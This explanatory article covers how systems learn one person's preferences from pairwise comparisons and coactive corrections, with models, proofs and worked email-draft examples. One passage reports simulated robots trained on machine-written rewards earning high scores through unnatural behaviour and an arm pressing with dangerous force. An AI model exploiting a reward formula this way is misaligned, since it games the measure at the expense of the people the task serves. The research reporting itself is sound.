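# Learning an individual's preferences from pairwise comparisons and coactive feedback

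## Learning what one person wants from comparisons and corrections

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers what people prefer from the choices they make. When the program serves one person, it tries to learn that person's utility function, a rule that gives higher numbers to options the person prefers more. The program can't observe these numbers directly, so it relies on the person's feedback. The person may pick the better of two options, which is a pairwise preference, or respond to the program's suggestion with something better, which is called coactive feedback. For example, an email assistant could show two drafts and ask which one the user would rather send, or it could write one draft and record what the user changes. Researchers have applied these methods to search engines, wearable robots and language models.

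The usual alternative is for a designer to write down the objective. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximize a number called the reward, and someone has to supply the formula that computes it. This works well enough for winning at chess but badly for comfort, style and taste.

### Why comfort and style resist a formula

Part of the trouble is that some objectives are hard to measure. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) use the example of a car journey, where time and cost can be measured directly in seconds and dollars but passenger discomfort has no such unit. The measurable stand-in they list for discomfort is the passenger's own satisfaction expressed as a number, which leaves the passenger to quantify it. They also note that experts commonly design reward functions by trial and error.

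Exoskeletons, powered frames that help a person walk, raise the same difficulty. Engineers can compute a gait that minimises the mechanical energy it uses, but Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, report that the relationship between the settings of that computation and what wearers like is not well understood. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, argue that a single physiological measure such as metabolic rate misses much of the wearer's experience, which depends on comfort, balance, fatigue and exertion.

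A designer can write a reward formula anyway, but it can produce strange behaviour. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model writes a reward, trains a simulated robot on it and then revises the reward. Of 67 learned behaviours for a simulated humanoid, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but two of the researchers watched the robots and judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-scripted behaviours, hopping while facing backward and rocking in place, earned about as much. A simulated robot arm scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed with over 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

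The two raters' judgements correlated at 0.83 on whether a robot had completed its task, but at only 0.54 on whether it had done so naturally. With two raters, it's hard to say how much of that gap is noise. If some of it is a real difference in taste, no single formula for "natural" would satisfy both, and a system would have to learn each person's version separately.

*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that users are often unsure of their own preferences. Asking for comparisons spares users from having to express their preferences as a formula, but it doesn't remove that uncertainty.

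### Comparing instead of scoring, correcting instead of perfecting

Asking a person to compare two things can be faster and more accurate than asking for a score for each. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, with 100 people per task. Some gave numbers, and others picked the larger of two. Comparing produced fewer errors and took less time in all seven tasks. When the task was to estimate distances between cities, the people who gave numbers put 46% of the pairs in the wrong order and took a median of 305 seconds, while those who compared got 17% wrong and took 84 seconds. Sorting a person's scores gives every comparison, but those comparisons can be less accurate than ones the person makes directly, because people evidently don't compare two things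 by scoring each and subtracting.

The evidence is weakest on matters of taste. Five of the tasks had right answers. The other two, rating advertising taglines and rating search results, did not, and they showed modest gaps (29% against 31%, and 22% against 27%). In those two tasks, "error" meant that people disagreed with one another, which isn't a mistake when they are judging by taste.

A comparison also carries only one bit, while a score from 0 to 100 can carry several. Shah and colleagues worked out when comparisons still give more accurate estimates. Suppose people make n judgements, spread evenly over d items. With scores, the average squared error per item is dσ²/n, where σ is the noise in a single score. With comparisons, the error also shrinks in proportion to d/n, but σ is replaced by the noise of a comparison and the constant is different. So comparisons are more accurate when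 their noise is low enough. The practical advice is to estimate both noise levels on a few items whose true values are known, but nobody has the true values for comfort or prose style.

Later studies of subjective judgement also favour comparisons over ratings. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings by both methods. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement among experts was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports that labelling was faster and more consistent with comparisons. Agreement between raters is indirect evidence about a single rater, since comparisons may only remove the effect of some people marking everything low. In the painting study, ratings still had the advantage of providing an absolute scale, whereas a preference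 for one painting over another doesn't show whether either is good.

Corrections address a different limitation, since someone who can't produce the best possible ranking of a million web pages can still spot a page that belongs higher up. *Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2015) describes a partnership between a user who can't search through all the alternatives and a system that doesn't have the user's utility function.

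### The terms, and four email drafts

Suppose a person asks an assistant for an email declining a meeting. The request is the context, x. Each draft the assistant could write is an option, y. Features are measured properties of an option, written as a list of numbers φ(x, y). Here there are two, brevity and formality, and each is either 0 or 1. Utility is a weighted sum of the features,

U(x, y) = w · φ(x, y),

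where w is a list of weights that the assistant cannot see. This is the linear form in Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, and it is a substantial assumption: it rules out, for instance, a person who likes formality only in long emails.

This person's weights are 0.8 for brevity and −0.6 for formality.

| Draft | In words | Brevity | Formality | Utility |
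|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | long and formal | 0 | 1 | −0.6 |
| B | long and casual | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | short and formal | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| D | short and casual | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

The assistant has the feature columns and lacks the last one.

The assistant first asks the person to compare B and C, and the person picks C. Both features are 1 higher in C than in B, so the two weights must add up to more than zero.

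Now suppose the assistant proposes A, and the person edits it into B, making the wording less formal but keeping the length the same. This edit is coactive feedback. B is better than A by 0.6, though D would have been better still. The edit lowered formality and changed nothing else, so the weight on formality must be negative.

If the linear form holds and the person made no mistakes, these two observations determine the order of all four drafts (D, C, B, A) but not the distances between them. Weights of 0.8 and −0.1 would have led to the same choice and the same edit.

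Regret is the utility lost by offering the system's choices instead of the best available ones. Offering A gives a regret of 1.4, the gap between D's utility of 0.8 and A's of −0.6. If an assistant offers A, then C, then D over three such requests, its regrets are 1.4, 0.6 and 0, which total 2.0 and average about 0.67 per round. Calculating regret requires the utilities in the hidden column, so exact figures come from mathematics and simulation.

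### Four signals a person can give

| Signal | What the person supplies | Who chooses the options | With the drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | A number for one option | The system | C gets 6 out of 10 |
| Comparison | The better of two options | The system chooses both | C over B |
| Improvement | An option better than the proposal | The system chooses the proposal, the person chooses the reply | A becomes B |
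| Optimal example | The best option there is | The person | D |

Researchers call learning from the first kind of signal a bandit problem, after the slot machine, and learning from the second a dueling bandit problem. In a dueling bandit problem, the system has to find good options by itself. If it only shows A against B, it will never learn how the person feels about brevity, because both drafts are long. A person who replies with an improvement can introduce an option the system had not tried. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, regard this as the main theoretical advantage of coactive learning over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF is the standard way of training language models on human judgements, and the model typically writes both candidates.

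An improvement is easy to mistake for an optimal example, which can lead the assistant to infer the wrong preferences. If the assistant treated the edited draft B as the person's ideal, it would conclude that the person prefers B to D. Because the two drafts differ only in brevity, it would then infer that this person dislikes short emails, the opposite of what they prefer. If it treated the edit as an improvement, it would conclude only that the person prefers B to A, which is true.

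People often suggest improvements without meaning to give feedback. A searcher who skips the first result and clicks on the second and fourth has implied a better ranking, with those two at the top. A viewer who ignores the recommended film and rents another has implied a better recommendation. This kind of feedback is easy to collect, but it needs interpretation, and a click is more ambiguous than an edit.

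Suggesting an improvement also takes more skill than comparing two options. Most people can say which of two gaits felt better, but few could specify one. In the exoskeleton method of Tucker and colleagues, wearers therefore compare gaits and can also suggest a change, such as a longer or shorter step. The algorithm stores each suggestion as another pairwise preference and can give it less weight than an ordinary comparison.

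### From Thurstone to coactive learning

The measurement of preference by comparison is about a century old. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone noted that an observer who compares the same two handwriting specimens on different days may give different answers, because the impression each specimen makes fluctuates. Thurstone used this inconsistency to measure how far apart the specimens lie on the observer's scale. If one specimen wins 55% of the time, the two are close together, and if it wins 99% of the time, they are far apart. Thurstone later called the unit of measurement "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value*, but pointed out that the method allows formal checks of internal consistency.

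*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the other main line of work to Ernst Zermelo, who published a model for rating chess players in 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered the model in 1952, and it carries their names. As in Thurstone's model, the chance of preferring one option to another depends on their difference in utility. The curve is slightly different, but in practice the two models usually give very similar results. Bradley's *Paired Comparisons* lists food technology, marketing research and sport as the most notable areas of use.

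Machine learning researchers began working seriously on the problem around 2000, with programs that learned rankings from pairs of examples. Most early methods learned from a fixed batch of data. Dueling bandits, which Yisong Yue, Thorsten Joachims and colleagues introduced in 2009, made the learning interactive by having the system choose which pair to show next. *Online Learning with Preference Feedback* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2011) introduced a model in which the user supplies the second option, and gave a simple algorithm with a bound on its regret. Their 2012 paper named the model coactive learning.

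### One person, or an average of many

Thurstone's law of comparative judgment, in its basic form, applies to a single observer who judges each pair many times. To use it on a group whose members judge each pair once, Thurstone had to assume that impressions across the group follow a bell curve. He considered this assumption safe as long as the group "is not split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular elements.

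Groups do split. Suppose a second email user also puts a weight of 0.8 on brevity, but +0.6 on formality where the first puts −0.6. The second user's favourite is C, which scores 1.4. Averaging the two sets of weights gives formality a weight of zero, so C and D tie at 0.8. The average describes someone who doesn't care about formality, though both users care about it a good deal. Whichever of the two drafts the system sends to everyone, one user gets a draft that scores 0.6 lower for them than the other draft would.

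Fitting a model to one person is limited by how many questions that person can answer. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, Thurstone put the ideal at several hundred judgements for every pair. The procedure in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025) learns each wearer's preference from 12 comparisons. Much of the reduction comes from using features. Because the drafts share features, a choice between B and C also gives information about A and D, so the system doesn't have to ask about every pair. But the features have to cover what the person cares about. If the person cares about warmth and nobody measured it, no number of comparisons will recover the right weights.

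### What each kind of evidence can establish

The 2012 paper by Shivaswamy and Joachims contains a proof, simulations and a study of real users, each supporting a different conclusion. The proof shows that average regret over T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√T if the user's utility is linear in the features and their replies improve enough on the proposals. It does not establish whether real people meet these conditions.

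In the film simulation, the researchers fitted a separate weight vector to each user's past ratings, and a program gave feedback according to those weights. Because the researchers knew the utilities hidden from the learning algorithm, they could compute regret exactly and vary the quality of the feedback. However, simulated feedback includes only the kinds of error that its programmer anticipated.

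The user study used records of 16 students answering questions with Google. Independent assessors judged that moving clicked results to the top improved the ranking on about 60% of queries and worsened it on about 10%. This supports the assumption that clicks can reveal improvements. The students never used the learning algorithm, so the study couldn't test whether it would have worked well for them.

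Trials that do put a learning system in front of people can test that, but experimenters can't observe the true utilities, so they have to ask people again. In the hip exoskeleton study, for example, wearers went through a second round of comparisons to validate the first. Success in such a test shows that the system predicts a person's choices, but not that those choices reflect what the person values. Behavioural experiments address that second question by changing how the options appear while keeping the options the same. Datasets of many people's judgements can show how much individuals differ, if they record who made each judgement. Deployed systems provide feedback from ordinary use, and more of it than any laboratory can collect. However, the system has already selected what its users see, and a click on the least bad item in a poor list is logged the same way as a click on something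 the person wanted.

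## Theory: what pairwise choices reveal about a utility function

The email example assumed that the person has a utility function, but not every pattern of preferences can be represented by one. With finitely many options, a utility function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that, of any two drafts, the person likes one at least as much as the other. Transitivity means that if the person likes D at least as much as C, and C at least as much as B, they also like D at least as much as B. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2024) gives the same result in terms of strict preference.

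The conditions are enough because each draft can be given a number equal to how many of the others the person likes less. A gets 0, B gets 1, C gets 2 and D gets 3, and these numbers reproduce every choice. But if someone prefers D to C, C to B and B to D, as people occasionally do, no numbers will work, because U(D) would have to be greater than itself.

When the set of options is infinite, even complete and transitive preferences may not have a utility function. Suppose length and formality can vary continuously, and a person always prefers the shorter email and uses formality only to break ties in length. No utility function can represent these preferences, because each length would need its own interval of the number line, and there are too many lengths for the intervals to fit without overlapping. Requiring preferences to be continuous, so that a small enough change to a draft can't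 reverse a strict preference, excludes such cases.

### Order and distance

The numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 put the drafts in the same order as the original utilities of −0.6, 0, 0.2 and 0.8. If only the order matters, the utility function is ordinal, and any transformation that preserves the order gives an equally valid one. In a cardinal utility function, the relative sizes of the gaps matter too, so we can only move the zero point or change the unit, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

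An assistant that always sends the best available draft only needs to know how the user ranks the drafts, but if it takes risks, it also needs to know the differences in utility between them. Suppose it can either send B or use a new template that produces D half the time and A the other half. With the original utilities, the template averages 0.1 and B scores 0, so the template is better on average. If A's utility were −3, the ranking would be the same, but the template would average −1.1 and B would be the better choice. Regret is also a sum of differences in utility, so it can't be calculated from the ranking alone.

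Economists usually measure the gaps by asking people to choose between gambles. Preference learning usually infers them from how inconsistently people choose.

### Deriving the Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models

Suppose a person's impression of a draft varies from one reading to the next. On a given occasion, draft y feels as good as U(y) + ε, where ε is random noise, and the person picks the draft that feels better. They choose D over C when

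U(D) + ε_D > U(C) + ε_C, or equivalently ε_C − ε_D < U(D) − U(C).

So the probability of choosing D is the probability that the difference between two noise terms falls below the utility gap. To calculate it, we have to assume a distribution for the noise.

Thurstone assumed a bell curve. If each noise term has standard deviation σ and the two are independent, their difference has standard deviation √2σ, and

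P(D beats C) = Φ((U(D) − U(C)) / √2σ),

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Statisticians call this the probit model.

The Bradley–Terry model follows from Gumbel noise, which has a slightly lopsided distribution. The difference between two independent Gumbel terms of unit scale follows the logistic curve, so

P(D beats C) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(D) − U(C))).

The gap between D and C is 0.6, so D is chosen over C with a probability of about 0.65. The gap between D and A is 1.4, so D is chosen over A with a probability of about 0.80. Normally distributed noise with the same variance gives 0.63 and 0.78, and telling the two models apart on these pairs would take thousands of answers.

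The Bradley–Terry model can be tested by checking whether the odds for different pairs are consistent. If someone picks D over C 65% of the time (odds of 1.82 to 1) and C over A 69% of the time (2.23 to 1), the model requires the odds of D beating A to be the product, about 4.06 to 1, which means picking D 80% of the time. More generally, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the model can represent a set of choice probabilities only if each option can be assigned a positive number so that the odds for every compared pair equal the ratio of the two options' numbers.

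### Fitting the weights

Suppose D wins 13 of 20 comparisons with C and 16 of 20 comparisons with A. Let b and f be the unknown weights on brevity and formality. Maximum-likelihood fitting finds the weights that make these 40 results most probable.

1. Express each utility gap in terms of the weights. D is as brief as C but less formal, so the gap is −f. D is briefer and less formal than A, so the gap is b − f.
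2. Convert the gaps to probabilities with the Bradley–Terry formula, written s(·), and add up the negative logarithms of the probabilities of the answers. The total, or loss, is −[13 ln s(−f) + 7 ln s(f) + 16 ln s(b − f) + 4 ln s(f − b)].
3. Start with both weights at zero. The model then predicts 10 wins for D in each set, and the loss is 27.7.
4. Compare the predictions with the results. D won 3 more times than predicted against C and 6 more against A. Multiply each surplus by the difference in features and add them up, which gives +6 for brevity and −9 for formality. Move the weights a small step in that direction and repeat.
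5. Stop when the predicted wins match the actual ones. This happens when −f = ln(13/7) = 0.62 and b − f = ln(16/4) = 1.39, so f is −0.62, b is 0.77 and the loss is 23.0.

The fitted weights are close to the true weights of −0.6 and 0.8 because the win counts in this example are almost exactly what the true weights predict. Real counts would vary more. The standard errors are about 0.47 for formality and 0.73 for brevity, so even after 40 answers the 95% interval for each weight includes zero.

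The fitted weights also predict that C would beat B 54% of the time, though the assistant never asked about that pair. The true figure is 55%, but the 95% interval around the prediction runs from 12% to 91%. An assistant that kept only the best-fitting weights could not calculate this uncertainty.

### Uncertainty about untested options

Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, keep track of this uncertainty by learning a probability distribution over utility functions. They also drop the assumption that utility is a weighted sum of features. Before seeing any answers, they assume that the utilities of any set of options follow a joint bell curve with mean zero. This is a Gaussian process. The covariance between two options depends on how similar they are:

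K(y, y′) = exp(−(κ/2) × the sum of squared differences between their features).

Options with nearly the same features have a covariance close to 1, so evidence that one is good raises the estimate for the other. The number κ controls how quickly this effect fades as options become less alike.

Thurstone's formula then gives the probability of each answer. Combining it with the initial assumption produces a distribution with no simple formula, so Chu and Ghahramani approximate it. They first find the most probable utilities by minimizing

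−Σ ln Φ(z_k) + ½ fᵀΣ⁻¹f.

Here f is the list of utilities, z_k is the winner's utility minus the loser's in answer k, divided by √2σ, and the Σ in the second term is the matrix of covariances. The first term penalizes utilities that make the answers improbable, and the second penalizes utilities that were improbable before any answers were given. Chu and Ghahramani prove that this function is convex, so any minimum a numerical search finds is the global one. They then use a Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around the solution, wide where the function is flat and narrow where it curves sharply.

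For example, suppose σ is 1 and D and A are so different that their covariance is zero. After the person picks D over A once, the estimates are 0.36 for D and −0.36 for A, and each standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.91. An untested draft, E, has a covariance of 0.8 with D and zero with A. Its estimate rises to 0.29, with a standard deviation of 0.94. Under the model, E has a 64% chance of beating A, compared with 65% for D.

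Benavoli and Azzimonti give a larger example with a simulated person, Alice, who compares home temperatures between 10 and 25 °C. Her utility has three peaks, for exercising, working and relaxing, so a linear function of temperature would fit it badly. After 19 error-free comparisons, none involving 18 °C, the model's prediction of whether Alice preferred 20 °C to 18 °C was uncertain. After 40 comparisons, the model gave a probability close to 1 that she did, though she had still not compared those two temperatures directly.

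The time to fit the model grows with the cube of the number of distinct options, which is manageable for a few hundred gaits or drafts. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) uses the same construction to match a user with a language model, treating each language model as an option. The uncertainty estimates depend on κ and σ. Chu and Ghahramani choose the values that make the observed answers most probable, but a dozen answers provide little information about either.

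### What comparisons leave undetermined

More data won't settle everything. Several changes to the utilities leave the person's choices exactly as they were:

| Change | Effect on choice probabilities |
|---|---|
| Add 10 to the utility of every option | None |
| Add 10 to every option for one request only | None |
| Double every utility and double the noise | None |
| Stretch some gaps but keep the order | None if choices are noiseless; otherwise they change |

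Comparing paintings couldn't show whether any of them was good because the utility function's zero point is arbitrary. Researchers set it by convention. For example, *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) requires the utilities to sum to zero.

The offset between contexts matters when a system compares scores across requests. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model scores two answers to one prompt at 101 and 100, and two answers to another at 1 and 0. The model ranks both pairs correctly, but it scores the better answer to the second prompt 99 points below the worse answer to the first, and nothing in the person's comparisons supports that gap. Xu and colleagues encourage the two scores in each pair to average zero, which would turn both pairs into 0.5 and −0.5. This makes the scores easier to use, but it can't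 show whether the person was happier with the answers to one prompt than to the other.

Pairwise choices don't reveal the scale of a utility function because they depend only on the ratio of the utility gap to the noise. Someone with strong preferences and erratic judgement can give the same answers as someone with weak preferences and steady judgement, so comparisons alone can't show that one person cares more than another. The usual Bradley–Terry formula fixes the noise at one unit, which obscures this ambiguity.

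Without noise, we can't recover even the relative sizes of the gaps between one person's utilities from their choices. If D beats C 20 times out of 20, the gap could be 0.01 or 100. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to perfectly consistent answers never converges, because the loss keeps falling as the weights grow towards infinity. Benavoli and Azzimonti's model for error-free choices avoids this by fixing the scale at 1 in advance. The sizes of its utility gaps therefore come from the initial assumptions rather than the person's choices.

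Apparent strength of preference is therefore a measure of how consistently a person chooses, which the noise model converts into a distance between utilities. Another way to get a unit of utility is to let the person report that they can't tell two options apart. In a model that Benavoli and Azzimonti adapt from the psychologist Duncan Luce, people express a preference only when the utility gap exceeds a threshold, the just noticeable difference. An answer of "no difference" means the gap is smaller than the threshold. The learner can measure utilities in units of that threshold if it assumes the threshold is the same for every pair.

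### When the noise model is wrong

The standard models assume that a person's impressions of all options are equally noisy. If the person reads some drafts carefully and skims others, a 65% win rate could mean a small gap in utility between two carefully read drafts or a large gap between two skimmed ones. The fitted model would assign the same gap to both pairs.

The shape of the noise distribution matters most for lopsided pairs. If one draft wins 65% of its comparisons and another wins 99.9%, the second draft's utility lead is about 11 times the first's under Bradley–Terry but only 8 times under Thurstone. A single misclick also pulls the Thurstone estimates much further, because Thurstone gives unlikely choices a much lower probability. When noise has the same variance in both models, a choice against a utility gap of 8 has a probability of about 1 in 3,000 under Bradley–Terry and 1 in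 190,000 under Thurstone. *POLAR* (Tucker, Li and colleagues, 2022), which presents a software toolbox for tuning robots to their users, reports that Bradley–Terry's logistic curve worked better in practice and attributes this to its greater allowance for unlikely answers.

A more serious failure occurs when no set of utilities can match the choice probabilities. Pukdee and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry fitting then finds the utilities whose predicted probabilities are closest to the actual ones, measured by average Kullback–Leibler divergence. Pairs that appear more often in the data count for more in this average, so the fitted utilities depend on which pairs the system asked about.

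For example, suppose someone picks draft D over C, C over B and B over D, each 70% of the time, and the system fits a separate utility to each draft. If it asks about all three pairs equally often, the best fit is a three-way tie. If it never asks about B and D, the best fit puts D on top and predicts that D would beat B 84% of the time, although B usually wins. If it never asks about D and C, the best fit puts C on top and D last.

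Even a perfect fit doesn't show that the scores measure anyone's utility. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry model can always represent the data when the winning and losing responses come independently from two sources. For example, a developer could take all the "good" answers from a strong language model and all the "bad" ones from a weak one, without asking a person to choose. The fitted score would measure how much more likely the strong model is to produce an answer than the weak one is.

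### Choosing pairs while serving the user

So far we have assumed that the system is given the pairs. It can learn faster if it chooses them itself, but its questions may annoy the person. For example, someone testing an exoskeleton has to walk in every gait they compare, including the uncomfortable ones.

The dueling bandit problem includes the loss from showing options worse than the best one. In each round the system picks two of K options and sees only which one wins. *Multi-dueling Bandits with Dependent Arms* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2017) defines regret by taking the best option's chance of beating each option shown, subtracting one half, and adding the two results. If D is the best draft and the assistant shows C and A, the regret is (0.65 − 0.5) + (0.80 − 0.5) = 0.45. Measured in utility, it would be 0.6 + 1.4 = 2.0. Regret is zero only when both options are as good as the best,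 so a system that has finished learning compares D with itself, which in practice means sending only D.

Showing only the current favourites risks missing something better, while testing everything equally wastes the person's time. Sui and colleagues' algorithm, Self-Sparring, balances the two by choosing at random according to its current beliefs. The version for unrelated options works as follows:

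1. Keep a count of wins, S, and losses, F, for each option.
2. For each option, draw a random number from a Beta(S + 1, F + 1) distribution. This is centred near the option's win rate and becomes narrower as the record grows.
3. Select the option with the highest number. Draw a new set of numbers to select its opponent.
4. Ask which of the two the person prefers and update both records.

A draft with one win and one loss has a wide distribution, so it sometimes draws a high number and gets another chance, while a draft with 5 wins and 45 losses almost never draws one. As D accumulates wins, it also becomes the usual opponent, so the other drafts' recent records increasingly show how often they beat D.

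Sui and colleagues prove that the total regret over T rounds grows in proportion to K ln(T)/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the best two options. This is the best possible rate, up to a constant factor. The result assumes that win probabilities rise roughly in line with utility gaps, and it holds only after some unspecified number of rounds. In a preliminary check, they compared Self-Sparring with earlier algorithms on 16 options, running each for 20,000 rounds, far more than one person would complete.

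When options are related, Self-Sparring models the utility function with a Gaussian process. It draws a utility function at random from its current distribution and selects the option that function ranks highest, then repeats the draw to select the option to compare it with. Each answer gives information about many options, so this is the version that suits a person with limited patience. The exoskeleton method of Tucker and colleagues builds on it. Sui and colleagues did not have a regret bound for this version, but they conjectured that one exists, and it did better than competing algorithms in their simulations.

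### Choosing pairs for information

When the aim is to learn someone's preferences as a whole rather than just find their favourite option, the system should ask for the most informative comparison, even if both options are mediocre.

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) did this for simulated driving in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. They begin with a distribution over the possible weights, and each answer makes some of them less plausible. If the person prefers D to C, for example, weights that favour formality become less likely. The algorithm picks the question expected to remove the most volume, meaning total plausibility. Sadigh and colleagues bound the number of rounds it needs, and in their simulations it approached the right reward faster than methods that did not choose or construct their own questions.

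A question can remove volume without teaching the system anything, though. Suppose the system asks the person to compare two identical drafts. Every set of weights gives either answer a probability of one half, so any answer halves the plausibility of every set. This removes half the volume but leaves their relative plausibility unchanged.

*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) deals with this by measuring information directly. It picks the question with the largest value of

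(uncertainty about the answer) − (average uncertainty that would remain if the weights were known).

The second term measures the person's own indecision. When the two drafts are identical, the terms are equal, so the system learns nothing from the answer. The best questions are those the person can answer easily but whose answers the system can't predict.

For example, the two email users from earlier both put 0.8 on brevity, but one puts −0.6 on formality and the other +0.6. Suppose the assistant starts with a 50% probability on each user. Comparing D with B gives no information about which one it is serving, because both users would pick D 69% of the time. Comparing D with A gives about 0.05 bits. Comparing D with C is the best question because the users lean in opposite directions, but their choices are so noisy that it gives only 0.06 bits. If the users never made mistakes, that question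 would identify the user and give a full bit.

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compares the two approaches with simulated users and with real people, who each answered 15 questions from each method. Choosing questions for their information led to faster learning in every case and fewer wrong answers, especially early on. That fits the theory, since people make fewer mistakes on questions they find easy.

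### How many comparisons are enough

Goldberger and Rudi (2026) study how many comparisons a system needs to identify the best k options with an error probability of at most δ. They start from a known lower bound of about ln(1/δ)/Γ comparisons on average, which applies to any reliable method as δ approaches zero. Γ is the most information per comparison that any mix of pairs can provide against the wrong answer that is hardest to rule out. Their algorithm learns the best mix as it runs and matches the bound, including the constant, in the limit of small δ.

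The bound is high for a single user. If C and D are the only options, Γ is the information that separates a 65% win rate from 50%, about 0.043. With δ at 5%, the formula gives roughly 70 comparisons, and halving the utility gap would roughly quadruple that. The hip exoskeleton procedure needed only 12 comparisons, partly because its settings share features and partly because a wearer loses little if the system confuses two settings that feel almost the same.

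Choosing pairs well helps most when there are many options. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a lower bound on the order of K² log K comparisons per problem when the system picks pairs of K candidate answers at random, against K log K when it picks them as a sorting algorithm would. For example, a person might compare 16 drafts with no shared features and never make a mistake. Only a direct comparison can settle the order of two drafts next to each other in the ranking, and random selection takes about 400 questions on average to include all 15 such pairs. A merge sort needs at most 49. The advantage is smaller if the system only has to find a good draft, since it can leave most of the ranking unsettled.

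The pairs also have to connect the options. According to Pukdee and colleagues, the amount of data the Bradley–Terry model needs depends on this connectivity and on the size of the utility gaps. If the assistant compares only A with B and C with D, and the drafts share no features, it can't rank B against C however many answers it collects. The same problem leaves the offsets between separate requests undetermined.

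Showing more options at once doesn't necessarily solve this problem. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) considers a person who sees three or more options and names only the best. In the worst case, the number of rounds needed to learn the full ranking grows in proportion to 1/(P_min ε²), where ε is the permitted error and P_min is how often the least popular option wins. If that option almost never wins, we can't tell from its wins how far behind the others it is. An assistant that shows four drafts and records only the favourite may find the best one quickly but will take much longer to learn the order of the rest.

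## Theory: learning from small improvements made by the user

With pairwise comparisons, the person can only choose among options that the system shows them. In coactive learning, they can reply with an option of their own. Shivaswamy and Joachims describe the interaction as a series of rounds, each with the same steps:

1. The system receives a context x_t, such as a request for an email.
2. It presents an option, y_t.
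3. The user returns an option they like better, ȳ_t, or keeps y_t if they have nothing better to offer.
4. The system updates its estimate of the user's weights.

The regret for the round is U(x_t, y*_t) − U(x_t, y_t), where y*_t is the best option available.

Shivaswamy and Joachims assume that the user picks roughly the best of the options they consider. Someone editing an email, for example, might think of two or three rewordings and choose the nicest.

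### How good the improvements need to be

If every improvement were tiny, the system might take forever to reach a good option. The theory therefore measures what fraction of the possible gain each reply achieves. Feedback is strictly α-informative if, in every round,

U(x_t, ȳ_t) − U(x_t, y_t) ≥ α [U(x_t, y*_t) − U(x_t, y_t)]

for some fixed α above 0 and at most 1. In the email example, changing A into B gains 0.6 out of a possible 1.4, so α can be at most 0.43.

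People make mistakes, so the noisy version of the definition subtracts an error, ξ_t, from the right-hand side. Suppose α is 0.5, the assistant shows C, and the person mistakenly returns B, which is worse. The reply should have gained at least 0.3 but lost 0.2, so the error is 0.5. Any reply satisfies this definition if the error is large enough, so the substantive assumption is that the errors are small on average.

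Feedback can also be α-informative in expectation, which only requires the user's replies to improve enough on average. Suppose the assistant shows B, and the user returns D three times out of four and A otherwise. The average gain is 0.45 out of a possible 0.8, so α is 0.56, even though a quarter of the replies make the email worse. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) uses this version for people correcting a robot's movements.

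### The preference perceptron

The simplest coactive algorithm is the preference perceptron, which Shivaswamy and Joachims published in 2011. It starts with every weight at zero. In each round it presents the option with the highest estimated utility, w_t · φ(x_t, y), and after the reply it changes the weights to

w_{t+1} = w_t + φ(x_t, ȳ_t) − φ(x_t, y_t).

For example, if the user's reply is shorter than the proposal, the weight on brevity goes up. If the user keeps the proposal, the weights stay the same. This version of the perceptron only needs a better answer after each attempt, whereas the standard perceptron, a classification method from the 1950s, needs the right one.

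Here is how it handles the four email drafts, assuming that it shows the worst draft whenever several tie for first place:

| Round | Weights (brevity, formality) | Shown | Returned | Gain | Regret | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | A | B | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.43 |
| 2 | (0, −1) | B | C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | C | D | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 4 | (1, −1) | D | D | 0 | 0 | any |

In round 2, the person shortens the email but also makes it more formal. This is still an improvement, but it cancels what the assistant had learned about formality, so the person has to correct the formality again in round 3. From round 4 on, the assistant always shows D. The total regret stays at 2.8, so the average after 100 such requests is 0.028.

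The final weights of 1 and −1 differ from the true weights of 0.8 and −0.6, and they give the wrong order, since B and C tie. The perceptron stops learning once the user stops correcting it, so it may find someone's favourite without learning how they rank the rest.

### Proof that average regret shrinks

Let R be the greatest length of any option's feature list and ‖w*‖ the length of the user's true weights, where length means the square root of the sum of squares. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that after T rounds

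average regret ≤ (Σ ξ_t)/(αT) + 2R‖w*‖/(α√T).

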